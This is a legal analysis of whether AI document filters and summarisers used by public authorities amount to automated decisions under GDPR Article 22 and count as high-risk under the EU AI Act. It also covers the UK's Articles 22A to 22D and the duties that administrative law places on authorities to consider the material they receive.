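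In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected that view. The Court held that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The calculation was profiling, so it met the condition on automated processing. For the condition on effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. Where a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

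The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not provide it either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

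Credit scoring could still be lawful after the ruling if a German statute on scoring authorised it with adequate safeguards. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to check this, which that court seriously doubted. The Court of Justice also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

Genicot observes that the same score may be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. This is awkward for the agency that produces the score, because it has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how its clients will use the score. A department with an in-house document filter has less of a problem, since it controls both the filter and what its staff do with the output. But the filter's legal status could still change without any change to the software. For example, if staff stop opening the slow queue because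 three colleagues have left, a label that used to be a suggestion now determines the outcome.

The judgment's formal answer concerns credit agencies and contracts. Genicot expects it to apply to any score that one body produces and another uses, whether the bodies are public or private. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public body later in December 2023. The Austrian employment service had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, each with different support, while counsellors made the final decision. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined the grouping, and sent the case back for findings on that point. Unlike a system that sorts letters, the program sorted people, but an official's power to overrule it was not enough to take it outside Article 22.

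### From a credit score to a filtered letter

An argument for treating a document filter in the same way needs three premises:

1. The filter settles what the official sees, or when.
2. What the official does for the sender depends heavily on this.
3. The effect on the sender is significant.

If all three are true, the filter's output is itself a decision about the sender, and Article 22 applies if no person was meaningfully involved in producing it.

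Whether a filter determines what an official sees is a question of fact that must be answered for each system. It does if the program files letters away unread, but not if staff open every letter on the day it arrives and use the label only to choose a form. Most systems fall in between. With the asylum summaries, for example, the caseworker has a shorter text in front of her but can open the full transcript. An authority that relies on staff being able to open the full file should be able to show how often they do.

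The premise about dependence is closest to SCHUFA, and an authority can test it with numbers. The Wiesbaden finding was about what banks do after a low score, and the equivalent for triage is what happens to urgent letters that the filter did not flag. Suppose there are 200 of these in a month. If staff find 150 in time during ordinary work, the filter does not determine the outcome for most senders. If they find ten, 95% of the letters end up where the filter sent them, which is close to the "almost all cases" of the judgment. An average over all post would hide this, because most letters are not urgent and little happens to them either way.

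One objection of principle to counting a filter as a decision is that an official who never sees a letter does not act at all, unlike a bank clerk who sees a low score and refuses a loan because of it. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who says that deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards them. He distinguishes this from steps that prepare, support or prevent a decision, and a filter that leaves a letter unread arguably prevents one.

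The Court of Justice asked how far the outcome depended on the score and did not consider what the bank clerk thought. An unread letter meets that test more clearly, because the clerk could have overruled the score, but an official cannot overrule a filter about a letter she doesn't know exists. Treating the filtering as a decision seems the better reading given the purpose of Article 22, but no ruling of the Court described here goes that far, and a cautious judge could decline to treat an omission as a decision.

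Many claims under Article 22 would fail because the effect on the person was not significant enough. A delay differs from a refusal because the office may still act later. But not all delays can be treated alike, since a delay's significance depends on how long the letter waits compared with how long its sender can wait.

#### Letters without an assessment or a person

Even if the three premises hold, some labels may not concern a person in the relevant sense. Recital 71 refers to decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone. The label "domestic abuse" is plainly about the writer's life, while "change of bank" describes a document. Article 22 could still cover the second kind of label, because profiling is only one kind of automated processing under the article, and Davis and Schwemer note that other kinds can in principle lead to a decision too. But SCHUFA's score was profiling,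 so the judgment offers little guidance on plain topic labels.

A document may also contain no personal data, such as an unsigned comment on a draft regulation, and then the GDPR does not apply to it. The GDPR still applies to a redacted letter if the department can link the text back to an identifiable person. DWP, for example, masks names before its model reads the text but keeps a reference number that leads back to the scan.

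#### Does the argument prove too much?

A spam filter also determines what officials see, and the argument would be flawed if it made every spam filter a decision-maker that needs its own statute. Most spam filtering is not significant enough to count as a decision about a person, because deleting an advertisement harms nobody. But a filter may occasionally delete an asylum seeker's evidence, and in that case it may be correct, if uncomfortable, to conclude that the filter is such a decision-maker.

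The word "solely" causes a more serious difficulty. Davis and Schwemer discuss a program that finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. They argue that a recommendation should count as a decision if it leads to a particular result for the person. They acknowledge the obvious objection that this would leave "solely" with no effect, because almost any decision includes some automated step, and a lawyer could always call that step a decision of its own.

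SCHUFA suggests that an automated step counts as a decision only if the later human action draws strongly on it. An official who reads the letter, looks at the label and often disagrees with it does not draw strongly on the label. The rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing would then still exclude systems in which people exercise real judgment at the stage that determines the outcome.

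The worry about a gap in protection is harder to apply to a department that runs its own filter. The Court stressed that three parties were involved and that the bank lacked the information OQ wanted, whereas such a department could explain its filter if it chose to. In one respect, though, the sender of an unread letter faces a wider gap than OQ did. OQ knew that a lender had refused her, but the sender gets no refusal, so if the filter made no decision, there may be no decision at all for her to challenge.

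### Decisions in several stages

Two years before the judgment, Binns and Veale examined systems that alternate automated and human steps. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), they identified five complications for Article 22, all of which arise in a post room.

The most important point for triage is that automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes, whatever people do afterwards. An office might have money for 50 emergency payments a week, with officials carefully choosing the recipients from the letters a filter has flagged. A person whose letter was not flagged cannot get a payment. The usual response to criticism of automated decisions is to make the last step more thorough, but that would not help her.

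Human input can also be limited to some of the people whose cases a system handles. In Whitemail, an analytics team assesses the letters that the Vulnerability Scanner flags, but the entry describes no equivalent check on letters the scanner does not flag. The claim that "a human reviews the output" is therefore true for the flagged letters but may be untrue, at that stage, for the much larger number of others.

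It is also hard to say which step is the decision. It could be the score, the comparison with the threshold, the routing to a queue, or the official's choice of which queue to open. Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, and the people who set the threshold months earlier had not looked at this claimant's letter. That weakens any argument a department might make that humans decided the case when they set the threshold.

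Binns and Veale also ask whether "significant" refers to effects a system could have or only to those it did have. If only actual harm counts, an authority cannot know in advance whether it needs a legal basis. If potential harm counts, the rule may cover thousands of letters that aren't urgent. For a scanner that looks for people at risk of suicide, potential harm seems the more workable test, because the department built the tool on the assumption that delay in these cases is dangerous.

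The remaining point is that focusing on the final step distracts from the importance of earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, called this perhaps the most significant of the article's five points. Earlier automated steps shape the options the final decision-maker sees, and people's tendency to accept a machine's output strengthens this effect.

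Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could work out clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic systems. In SCHUFA, the court has since addressed one arrangement, holding that a score counts as a decision when somebody relies heavily on it. The court did not address systems that handle some people's cases by hand and others' by machine, or say whether potential effects are enough.

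### Four cases under Article 22

Suppose that the authority in each of the following cases is in the EU.

The claimant who fled her husband scores 0.82 for domestic abuse, below the 0.85 threshold, so her urgent letter goes into the slow queue and nobody opens it for nine days. This is the best case for applying Article 22. The score estimates something about her personal situation, no human took part in the sorting, and nine days without money for food is a significant effect. The authority's best defence is that staff normally clear the slow queue within a day and her letter was an exception. If its records support this, the authority does not draw strongly on the score, but the defence fails if the queue usually takes nine days.

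**Medical evidence dropped from a summary.** A man applies for a disability benefit. His file has 80 pages, the summary leaves out a consultant's letter, and an official who has read only the summary refuses the claim. Because a human signed the decision, the man would have to show that the summary largely determined it for Article 22 to apply. That is difficult because a summary, unlike a low credit score, does not point towards approval or refusal. His argument is stronger if the letter was the only evidence on one of the legal criteria, since the refusal then follows almost automatically from the omission. He also needs Article 22 less than the woman does, because he has received a refusal that he can appeal. He can attach the letter again if he realises that its absence was the problem.

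Whether marking an email as needing no reply counts as a decision about a person depends on who wrote it and why, so a ministry cannot classify all such marks the same way. A man who insults the minister and asks for nothing loses very little if nobody replies, but a woman who describes her brother's torture in a foreign prison and asks for help may lose a great deal if a filter treats her description as offensive. A court might still ask what a reply would have changed, and the effect is hard to prove if the ministry would have done nothing for her brother anyway. Having someone click through a list of marked emails would not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22, because token human involvement is not enough.

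A haulage firm objects to a proposed road charge, and a model that sorts the consultation responses puts the firm's main point under "other", a category that the minister's briefing doesn't mention. The charge could cost the firm a great deal of money, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not help, because the GDPR protects natural persons. The name and email address of the employee who signed the response are personal data, but the grouping is not a decision about her. Even a private citizen who objected would struggle to rely on Article 22, since the charge applies to everyone and the label does not single them out. The firm would have to argue under administrative law that the authority failed to consider its response.

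Data protection law therefore gives the firm no protection, although the omission might affect it more than a lost email affects most citizens. The AI Act uses a list of high-risk uses and a separate exemption for preparatory tasks, rather than a test of whether a decision occurred.

### The British test of meaningful human involvement

British law used to be almost identical. The main difference in the former British text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, was that only domestic law could authorise an automated decision. Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the new articles.

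Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulations which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

The greater change is to the consequences once a decision counts as solely automated. In the EU, the authority has broken the law unless an exception applies. In the UK, it may generally go ahead if it tells the person about the decision, lets her make representations, and enables her to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK keeps the older, stricter approach for significant decisions based on sensitive data, which require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authorisation.

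This exception is important for tools like Whitemail because suicide, self-harm and drug misuse are health matters. If a British court held that leaving a letter unflagged was a solely automated decision, the relaxed rule might not help DWP. DWP's redaction of protected characteristics would be a weak defence, since the scanner needs some of that health information to work.

The British test also leaves open which step counts as the decision. A case manager who reads a letter and adjusts a payment is meaningfully involved in that decision, but no one has to be involved when the scanner finds that another letter can wait. If that finding is only preparation for a decision, DWP's position is sound and the safeguards never apply. If the finding is itself a decision, DWP must notify the person who sent the letter. A British judge could follow SCHUFA on this point but doesn't have to.

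### The proposal to amend Article 22

The EU may change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. It would have replaced the article's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions would have stayed much the same, so the dispute is partly about how courts would read unclear cases. A judge who starts from a prohibition has more reason to interpret "decision" broadly.

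The member states' governments, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to have dropped it. The Council's later draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores people's right not to be subject to such decisions. It keeps the Commission's clarification that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

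The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, as interpreted in SCHUFA.

The clarification on contracts would make little difference to a benefits office or a ministry, because they would still need a law authorising automated decisions. The May draft adds several definitions to the GDPR but does not define "decision".

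## Which document filters EU law treats as high risk

Under the AI Act, a filter's risk class depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it. The provider determines the class before anyone uses the filter, and a high-risk filter is then subject to testing, logging, oversight and registration duties.

The most detailed reading of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to a software vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. None had appeared by early December, so the Commission may still change any of its examples. The exemptions and the rule on profiling are more settled because they are in the Act itself. The Commission acknowledges that even the final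 guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### The listed uses

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because Annex III lists its use. Only the annex matters for systems that sort letters. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex gives an exhaustive list of uses within each area, so a program is not high-risk merely because a benefits office or a police force runs it.

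The most important entry for a benefits office is point 5(a). It covers systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other entries that could involve incoming documents cover job applications, emergency calls, evidence in criminal investigations, and applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

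The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a supplier presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended. A department also becomes a provider if it has a filter built for its own use, or if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. A benefits office that prompts a general chatbot to rank claims by eligibility would probably become a provider if the supplier had clearly ruled out such uses.

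### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if the provider can show that it is intended for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
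- a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Commission calls this mechanism "the filter", a term unrelated to document filters. The exemptions for improving finished work and checking past decisions both require a human to have acted already, so they rarely help a program that sorts post before anyone reads it. To be exempt, such a program needs to perform a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one.

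In the Commission's view, a system does more than a procedural task if it makes a value judgement about the material, for example by labelling it "useful" or "less useful" or by giving it a score or rank. This interpretation is narrower than Recital 53 of the Act read alone, which would exempt most topic labelling because one of its examples of a procedural task is classifying incoming documents into categories.

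Its main illustration is a program that scans visa files, converts them to text, sorts the items into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. This kind of labelling can be exempt as long as the program does not rank documents based on an evaluation, filter them out, hide them, suggest next steps or assess credibility.

The line between exempt and high-risk filters is not entirely clear. The Commission would also exempt a program that detects incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants. If the program wrongly marks a form as incomplete, the claim stops, possibly before an official has seen it. The applicant learns that something went wrong, unlike someone whose letter is filtered out without notice, but she may lose weeks of benefit.

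A provider whose system sets documents aside could instead try to rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks, since the passage on "useful" labels concerns only procedural tasks. Preparation includes indexing, searching and linking files. It can also include giving the official general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not evaluating the case at hand or making a recommendation about it. One of the Commission's examples is a program that collects convictions and probation reports and pre-sorts them into a case file before officers assess the risk of reoffending. A provider might argue that leaving out irrelevant pages is similar.

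The argument that a document filter is exempt should fail if a missing page could change the outcome. The Commission wants all four exemptions read narrowly, and in light of the general condition that the system must not materially influence decisions. But a provider that believes its program discards only irrelevant pages will conclude that it meets this condition. Someone would have to read a sample of the discarded pages to check that belief, and the written assessment the Commission describes does not include such a test.

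### Profiling, human review and split systems

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is procedural or preparatory and would otherwise be exempt. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. The Commission says that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling means evaluating a person, which involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. On this view, the label "change of bank" is not profiling, but a score for the likelihood that a writer is suicidal or has an abusive partner probably is. Profiling does not by itself put a system on the list, except in criminal investigations, where it is a listed use.

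A provider cannot call a system low-risk just because its manual requires an official to confirm every result. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid that classification. How people use the output matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into harmless parts. If the parts together materially influence decisions in individual cases, the Commission assesses them as one system, and a part that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. For example, software that recognises the characters in a letter might be exempt as a separate product, but it is part of a high-risk system if its text feeds a program that ranks benefit claims. A part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable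 and its output does not shape how officials examine the case.

### Benefit claims in the draft guidelines

The Commission applies these rules to a series of systems that support decisions on benefits and public services.

| What the system does | Class in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses eligibility for unemployment or income support and prioritises applications accordingly | High-risk | It influences who gets support, and when |
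| Flags sickness benefit claims for possible errors or fraud, which a case handler then examines | High-risk | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal |
| Assesses whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth | High-risk | The assessment is a decisive step, even if a handler forwards the file |
| Indicates which office or person should assess an application | Outside the list | It does not evaluate eligibility |
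| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Listed but exempt | The handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Translates applications from a foreign language | Listed but exempt | The step is unavoidable but does not decide eligibility |

The entry on prioritising claims matters for triage because the Commission counts the timing of payment as an effect, so a system can be high-risk even if everyone who qualifies is eventually paid. But the system in this example assesses eligibility and then orders the claims by the result. A program that ranks letters by urgency, without considering whether the writer qualifies for anything, is harder to classify.

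If an office in the EU used DWP's Vulnerability Scanner, whether it was high-risk would depend on how the office used its flags. The Commission excludes systems that identify people in need of preventive care from the high-risk list, provided that nobody uses the output to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access to the service. If the scanner's flags determined who was first in line for an emergency payment, it would probably be high-risk, and the profiling rule would prevent an exemption. If a flag only prompted a phone call from a specialist, the scanner's status would depend on whether that call counted as an essential service.

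Allocating a claim to a handler is usually harmless by comparison. Sending claims from Lyon to the Lyon office involves no judgement about the claimants. But if a program sends "doubtful" claims to a special team, choosing the team involves an evaluation, and the example about outside examination suggests that the system is then high-risk. Even neutral allocation can affect when a claim is decided if one team is six months behind and another is up to date, which the draft's example does not address.

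The most questionable distinction is between setting priorities and summarizing. A program that puts a claim tenth instead of second is high-risk even though the handler may later read every page of it, while a program that shortens 80 pages of medical evidence to one is exempt even though it may leave out the page on which the claim depends. The Commission exempts summaries because it assumes the handler goes back to the full reports, so the exemption is justified only if handlers do so.

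### When handlers stop reading the originals

A handler who has to review the relevant information in the reports must know what is relevant, and she may base that judgment on the summary itself.

A summary tool could remain exempt even if handlers gradually stop opening the medical reports it summarizes. Its class depends on its intended purpose, and the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, as use outside that purpose.

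A provider's manual may not be enough to keep its system out of the high-risk category. The sales material, as well as the manual, defines the system's intended purpose, including its conditions of use. The Commission says a supplier of a general-purpose system cannot exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a provider that advertises "no more reading medical reports" should not be able to rely on a sentence in the manual telling handlers to read them.

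If a department's managers tell staff to decide from summaries alone, they have arguably given the tool a new purpose, and the department then takes on the provider's duties. Targets that leave staff ten minutes for an 80-page file could have the same effect without any instruction, but a regulator would find that much harder to prove.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the Act, can review a provider's classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. To review the classification of a summary tool, the authority would need to know how often handlers open the original documents. The Act's logging duties would not provide this information because they do not apply to exempt systems.

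One weakness of classifying systems before use is that a summary could be exempt from the high-risk duties and still lead to a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The SCHUFA test depends on how much the decision-maker actually relies on the summary.

### Registration of exempt systems

A provider that claims an exemption assesses its own system, and nobody has to approve the result. The provider must record the assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. The record covers the system's intended purpose, why its use is listed, which exemption applies, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

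The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, kept this registration duty. Its recitals describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But the amendment removed from the form the short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it is available. The public can still see the system's name, provider, purpose and claimed exemption. The reasons remain in the provider's own record, which national authorities can request.

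The EU database gives little help to a claimant whose benefits office uses an exempt system, because public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems but not of exempt ones. If her medical evidence disappeared from a summary, she could find the tool in the database. But unless the office built the tool itself, she could not learn there whether the office, or anyone else in her country, uses it.

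Under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the EU database entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. An exempt system's entry also omits the exemption the provider relied on. A program that sorts asylum files could therefore be exempt from the main duties without applicants or their lawyers being able to learn that it exists.

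### Dates and systems already in use

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

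The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The registration article is in a later section, but it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply, because no system is formally high-risk or exempt before then.

If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change to its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that starts ranking claims in November 2027 could therefore do so for two years and eight months without the high-risk duties, while an office that introduces a different system a month later has to comply from the first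 day.

Whether a filter gets extra time depends on when the first unit of its type and model went on the market or into service. Later units get the same extra time if the design stays the same, so a supplier could sell an old filter to new offices after December 2027. This gives public bodies a reason to buy early and make few changes.

What counts as a significant change is less clear for software that relies on a language model. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt surely does not count. The amendment does not address whether replacing the model with its successor is a change of design, but there is a good argument that it is, because the filter could then miss different letters. If that argument is right, the extra time could end when a supplier retires the old model, regardless of the office's plans.

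### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before a public authority first uses a high-risk system, Article 27 requires it to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The authority has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the people and groups likely to be affected, and the specific harms they could suffer;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
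- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

Private companies that provide public services have the same duty, except for systems in critical infrastructure. The authority must update the assessment when the facts change and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The EU database entry includes a summary, except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where the entry is restricted and omits the summary.

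A serious assessment of a filter that ranks benefit claims would start with the claims at the bottom of the list. It would estimate how long they wait, who sends them and how much a wrong placement harms the sender. An assessment that covered only the claims officials see promptly would leave out the people most exposed to the filter's errors.

Many authorities already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The amendment lets them refer to that assessment or copy relevant parts into the new one, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, will provide a questionnaire. But a data protection assessment often concentrates on who can see the data and how long the office keeps it. A filter could do well on both and still leave a third of urgent claims unread. An authority can therefore reasonably reuse the old description of the system, but reusing the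 old section on harm risks missing failures of this kind.

An authority that uses an exempt or unlisted system has no duty under Article 27, so the AI Act does not require it to examine these effects.

### Ministers' mail and consultation responses

Annex III lists no use that covers letters to ministers, consultation responses, requests for official information or briefings for policy staff. A foreign ministry in the EU could run a copy of Correspondence Triage, including the "No Response Required" step, without any high-risk duties. Those duties would apply only if the ministry also intended the tool for a listed use, such as assessing visa applications that arrive in the same mailbox.

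A system that sorts the haulage firm's objection to a road charge is also outside the list, because the list does not mention consultations and its benefits entry covers only systems that assess natural persons. In the Commission's view, the entry on evaluating evidence does not cover police programs that preselect large volumes of suspected child abuse images or flag sex advertisements that may involve trafficking, although another entry might.

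Filters outside the list do not have to be registered either. Oddly, the EU database may therefore list as exempt a program that files benefit claims into fixed folders, but it does not list one that decides which letters to a minister go unanswered. Users and providers of unlisted systems still have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the amendment they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

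The argument for leaving this mail out is that full high-risk duties would be disproportionate. Most letters to ministers express an opinion, and their senders lose little if the reply is late or never comes. The duties would require documentation, testing and monitoring for tools that mostly save clerks some typing, and a small ministry might keep its backlog rather than take them on. The GDPR and national administrative law still apply. The Commission also reviews the list every year and can add uses in the eight areas if they pose comparable risks.

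People in trouble do not always write to the right office. The Commission classes a chatbot as high-risk if it assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. But if someone describes a plan to kill herself in an email to a minister, no listed use covers the program that processes it. Most of the listed uses also concern the treatment of individuals, whereas a filter that drops an argument from a consultation may affect everyone bound by the new rule.

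Cost is a convincing reason not to apply every high-risk duty to every mailbox filter. It is a much weaker reason not to require a short entry in a public register and a written explanation of what the filter withholds, since the Act already requires roughly that of exempt systems.

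## Whether an authority has considered what no official read

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act's high-risk rules help the haulage firm whose objection to a road charge ended up under "other". But the firm and the claimant whose letter lay unopened for nine days can both rely on an older rule, which requires a public authority to consider relevant material before it makes a decision. This rule covers companies as well as people, and it applies even when no personal data is involved and whether a clerk or a program mislaid the letter. It has never required an authority to read everything, so the difficulty is deciding how much may be left unread.

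### Careful examination in EU law

In the leading EU case, *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), a Munich university imported a microscope from Japan and asked for an exemption from customs duty, which it could have only if nobody in the Community made an equivalent instrument. The European Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts, and the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. According to the case summary on the legal database Lexploria, an institution with wide room for judgement must "examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case". The person concerned also has a right to make their views known.

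The Commission admitted that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information. Nothing showed that the experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or that they had asked anyone who did. This part of the judgment applies well to document filters. An authority may rely on an intermediary, but if it always follows the intermediary's view, the intermediary has to be competent. By that reasoning, an authority would struggle to defend a filter for domestic abuse if nobody had measured its recall.

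Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken. It binds only EU institutions and bodies, but national authorities owe a similar duty under general principles when they apply EU law. In *M.M.* (C-277/11, 2012), an Irish asylum case, the Court held that the authorities must also pay due attention to what the applicant has submitted. An asylum office therefore doesn't meet this duty if it accepts a statement but its software leaves it out of everything the caseworker reads. This right helps the haulage firm less, because a road charge is a general measure.

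Outside the scope of EU law, national rules apply. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has required an authority that uses automatic systems to issue decisions to consider significant facts a person has supplied, even if the automatic procedure would miss them. But this provision concerns decisions issued by machine, so a filter that sorts letters for a human decision-maker is at best a similar case.

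### How much must reach the decision-maker in English law

During the Second World War the Commissioners of Works requisitioned a factory, and its owners complained that an official had made the order instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal ruled against them in *Carltona* (1943) because the functions of ministers are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" (quoted in FTB Chambers' *Government Powers*, 2020). An official can therefore exercise the minister's powers in the minister's name, and the minister remains responsible.

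*Carltona* settles who may decide. It leaves open what that person must know, which the Court of Appeal considered in *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health* (2005), a challenge to regulations on the herbal product kava-kava. The court held that the minister's ignorance of certain research did not invalidate the regulations, but it rejected the government's argument that a minister knows whatever his civil servants know. Lord Justice Sedley thought it would be an embarrassment if a minister or civil servant could lawfully decide something they knew nothing about just because a colleague knew all about it.

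The High Court (2022) set out the resulting test when Friends of the Earth and others challenged the government's Net Zero Strategy. A minister may rely on a briefing and need not read the underlying papers. The decision is unlawful only if the briefing leaves out something significant that the minister had to consider. A minister has to consider something if the legislation requires it, expressly or by implication, or if it is so "obviously material" that ignoring it would be irrational.

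The facts resemble a filtering problem. Officials had calculated how much each policy would cut emissions and found that the measurable policies together would achieve 95% of the reduction required for 2033 to 2037. The minister received the total and a list of policies, but no figures for individual policies or explanation of which ones would make up the missing 5%. He therefore could not judge whether the strategy depended too heavily on one doubtful measure. The decision was unlawful even though the department had this information. According to the High Court's *FoE v BEIS summary* (2022), the judge ordered the government to put a new report before Parliament by the end of March 2023.

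The test concerns matters, not documents, so if 300 people make the same point and the filter loses one of their letters, the authority has still considered the point. Losing a unique document is more dangerous, and a benefit claimant's letter about her own circumstances is nearly always unique. The test is also hard to meet for the person who relies on it, because most omitted facts are neither required by statute nor obviously material.

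A sender can't overcome this by arguing that the authority "had" the letter. In *Terence Geoffrey Best and others v Secretary of State for Environment* (1997), a planning objector's lawyer argued that the Secretary of State knew the contents of a letter lying in the department's post room. The judge said this argument had an air of unreality, which the case note considered a generous description. The same reasoning counts against a department that cites a log entry as proof that it considered a letter, because a letter that has reached only the server is in much the same position as one in the post room.

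The sender would do better to argue that the authority failed to find out what it needed to know. Since *Tameside* (1976), English courts have required decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves. A department that tested its filter and read samples of the letters it rejected can say its steps were reasonable even though the filter wrongly rejected one. Good testing is not a defence, however, if the statute required the department to consider the missing fact.

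### The defence that officials have always sorted the post

A department defending triage has a good case. Ministers have never generally read the post themselves, and few senior officials have. Clerks open it, discard duplicates, summarise what remains and pass on a fraction. The courts have accepted this for decades, and not only in England. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), the High Court of Australia thought it reasonable for a minister to rely on a departmental summary, and saw no ground for complaint if it omitted something insignificant. If the law allows a clerk to do this work, it would be odd to forbid a program that does it more accurately. The volume of post, which was the reason for *Carltona*, is also far greater now.

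Of the two replies, the one about delegation seems to me the weaker. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026), a set of slides, lists triage as a form of automated decision-making and raises unlawful delegation, with a question mark, as a possible challenge. *Carltona* lets officials exercise a minister's powers, and a model is not an official. But sorting letters usually doesn't involve exercising any statutory power, so the objection becomes serious only if the program finishes the matter itself, for example by rejecting an application as incomplete.

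The better reply is that officials do more than sort letters. A clerk who leaves a letter out of the bundle has read it and judged it unimportant. A colleague can ask her why, and if a later letter makes the first one important, she may remember it. If the department tells a court that the omitted letter was insignificant, it can point to someone who thought so at the time. If a filter left the letter out, nobody would have formed a view of it until the claim arrived, and courts are wary of reasons that an authority produces afterwards.

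In some post rooms, the person opening envelopes may be a contractor's temporary worker who never sees the case file and soon forgets the letter. A model that records its label and score for each letter leaves better evidence than such a worker does. A department that replaced agency staff with a model has therefore lost less than one that replaced experienced caseworkers.

Officials also answer for their work. In *Carltona*, Lord Greene said that a minister who gave an important matter to an official too junior to handle it would have to answer for this in Parliament. The same can apply to choosing a model that is too weak for the job. But members of Parliament can hold a minister to account for that choice only if they know how well the model performs. When one of them asked how effective DWP's letter scanning was, the minister gave no figures.

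Sometimes a statute requires more than a good summary. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had banned the building of a bridge to protect an Aboriginal site. Some of the representations he received contained secrets that only women were allowed to read, so a female adviser read them for him. The court held that the Act required him to consider the representations himself, though his staff could help. Australian rulings do not bind European courts, but a European statute that names the person who must consider representations could lead to the same result. In that case, neither another official nor a model could consider them on that person's behalf.

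English judges have had little chance to apply any of this to language models. Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, said in a speech on automated decisions that there had been only limited discussion of how AI might affect judicial review.

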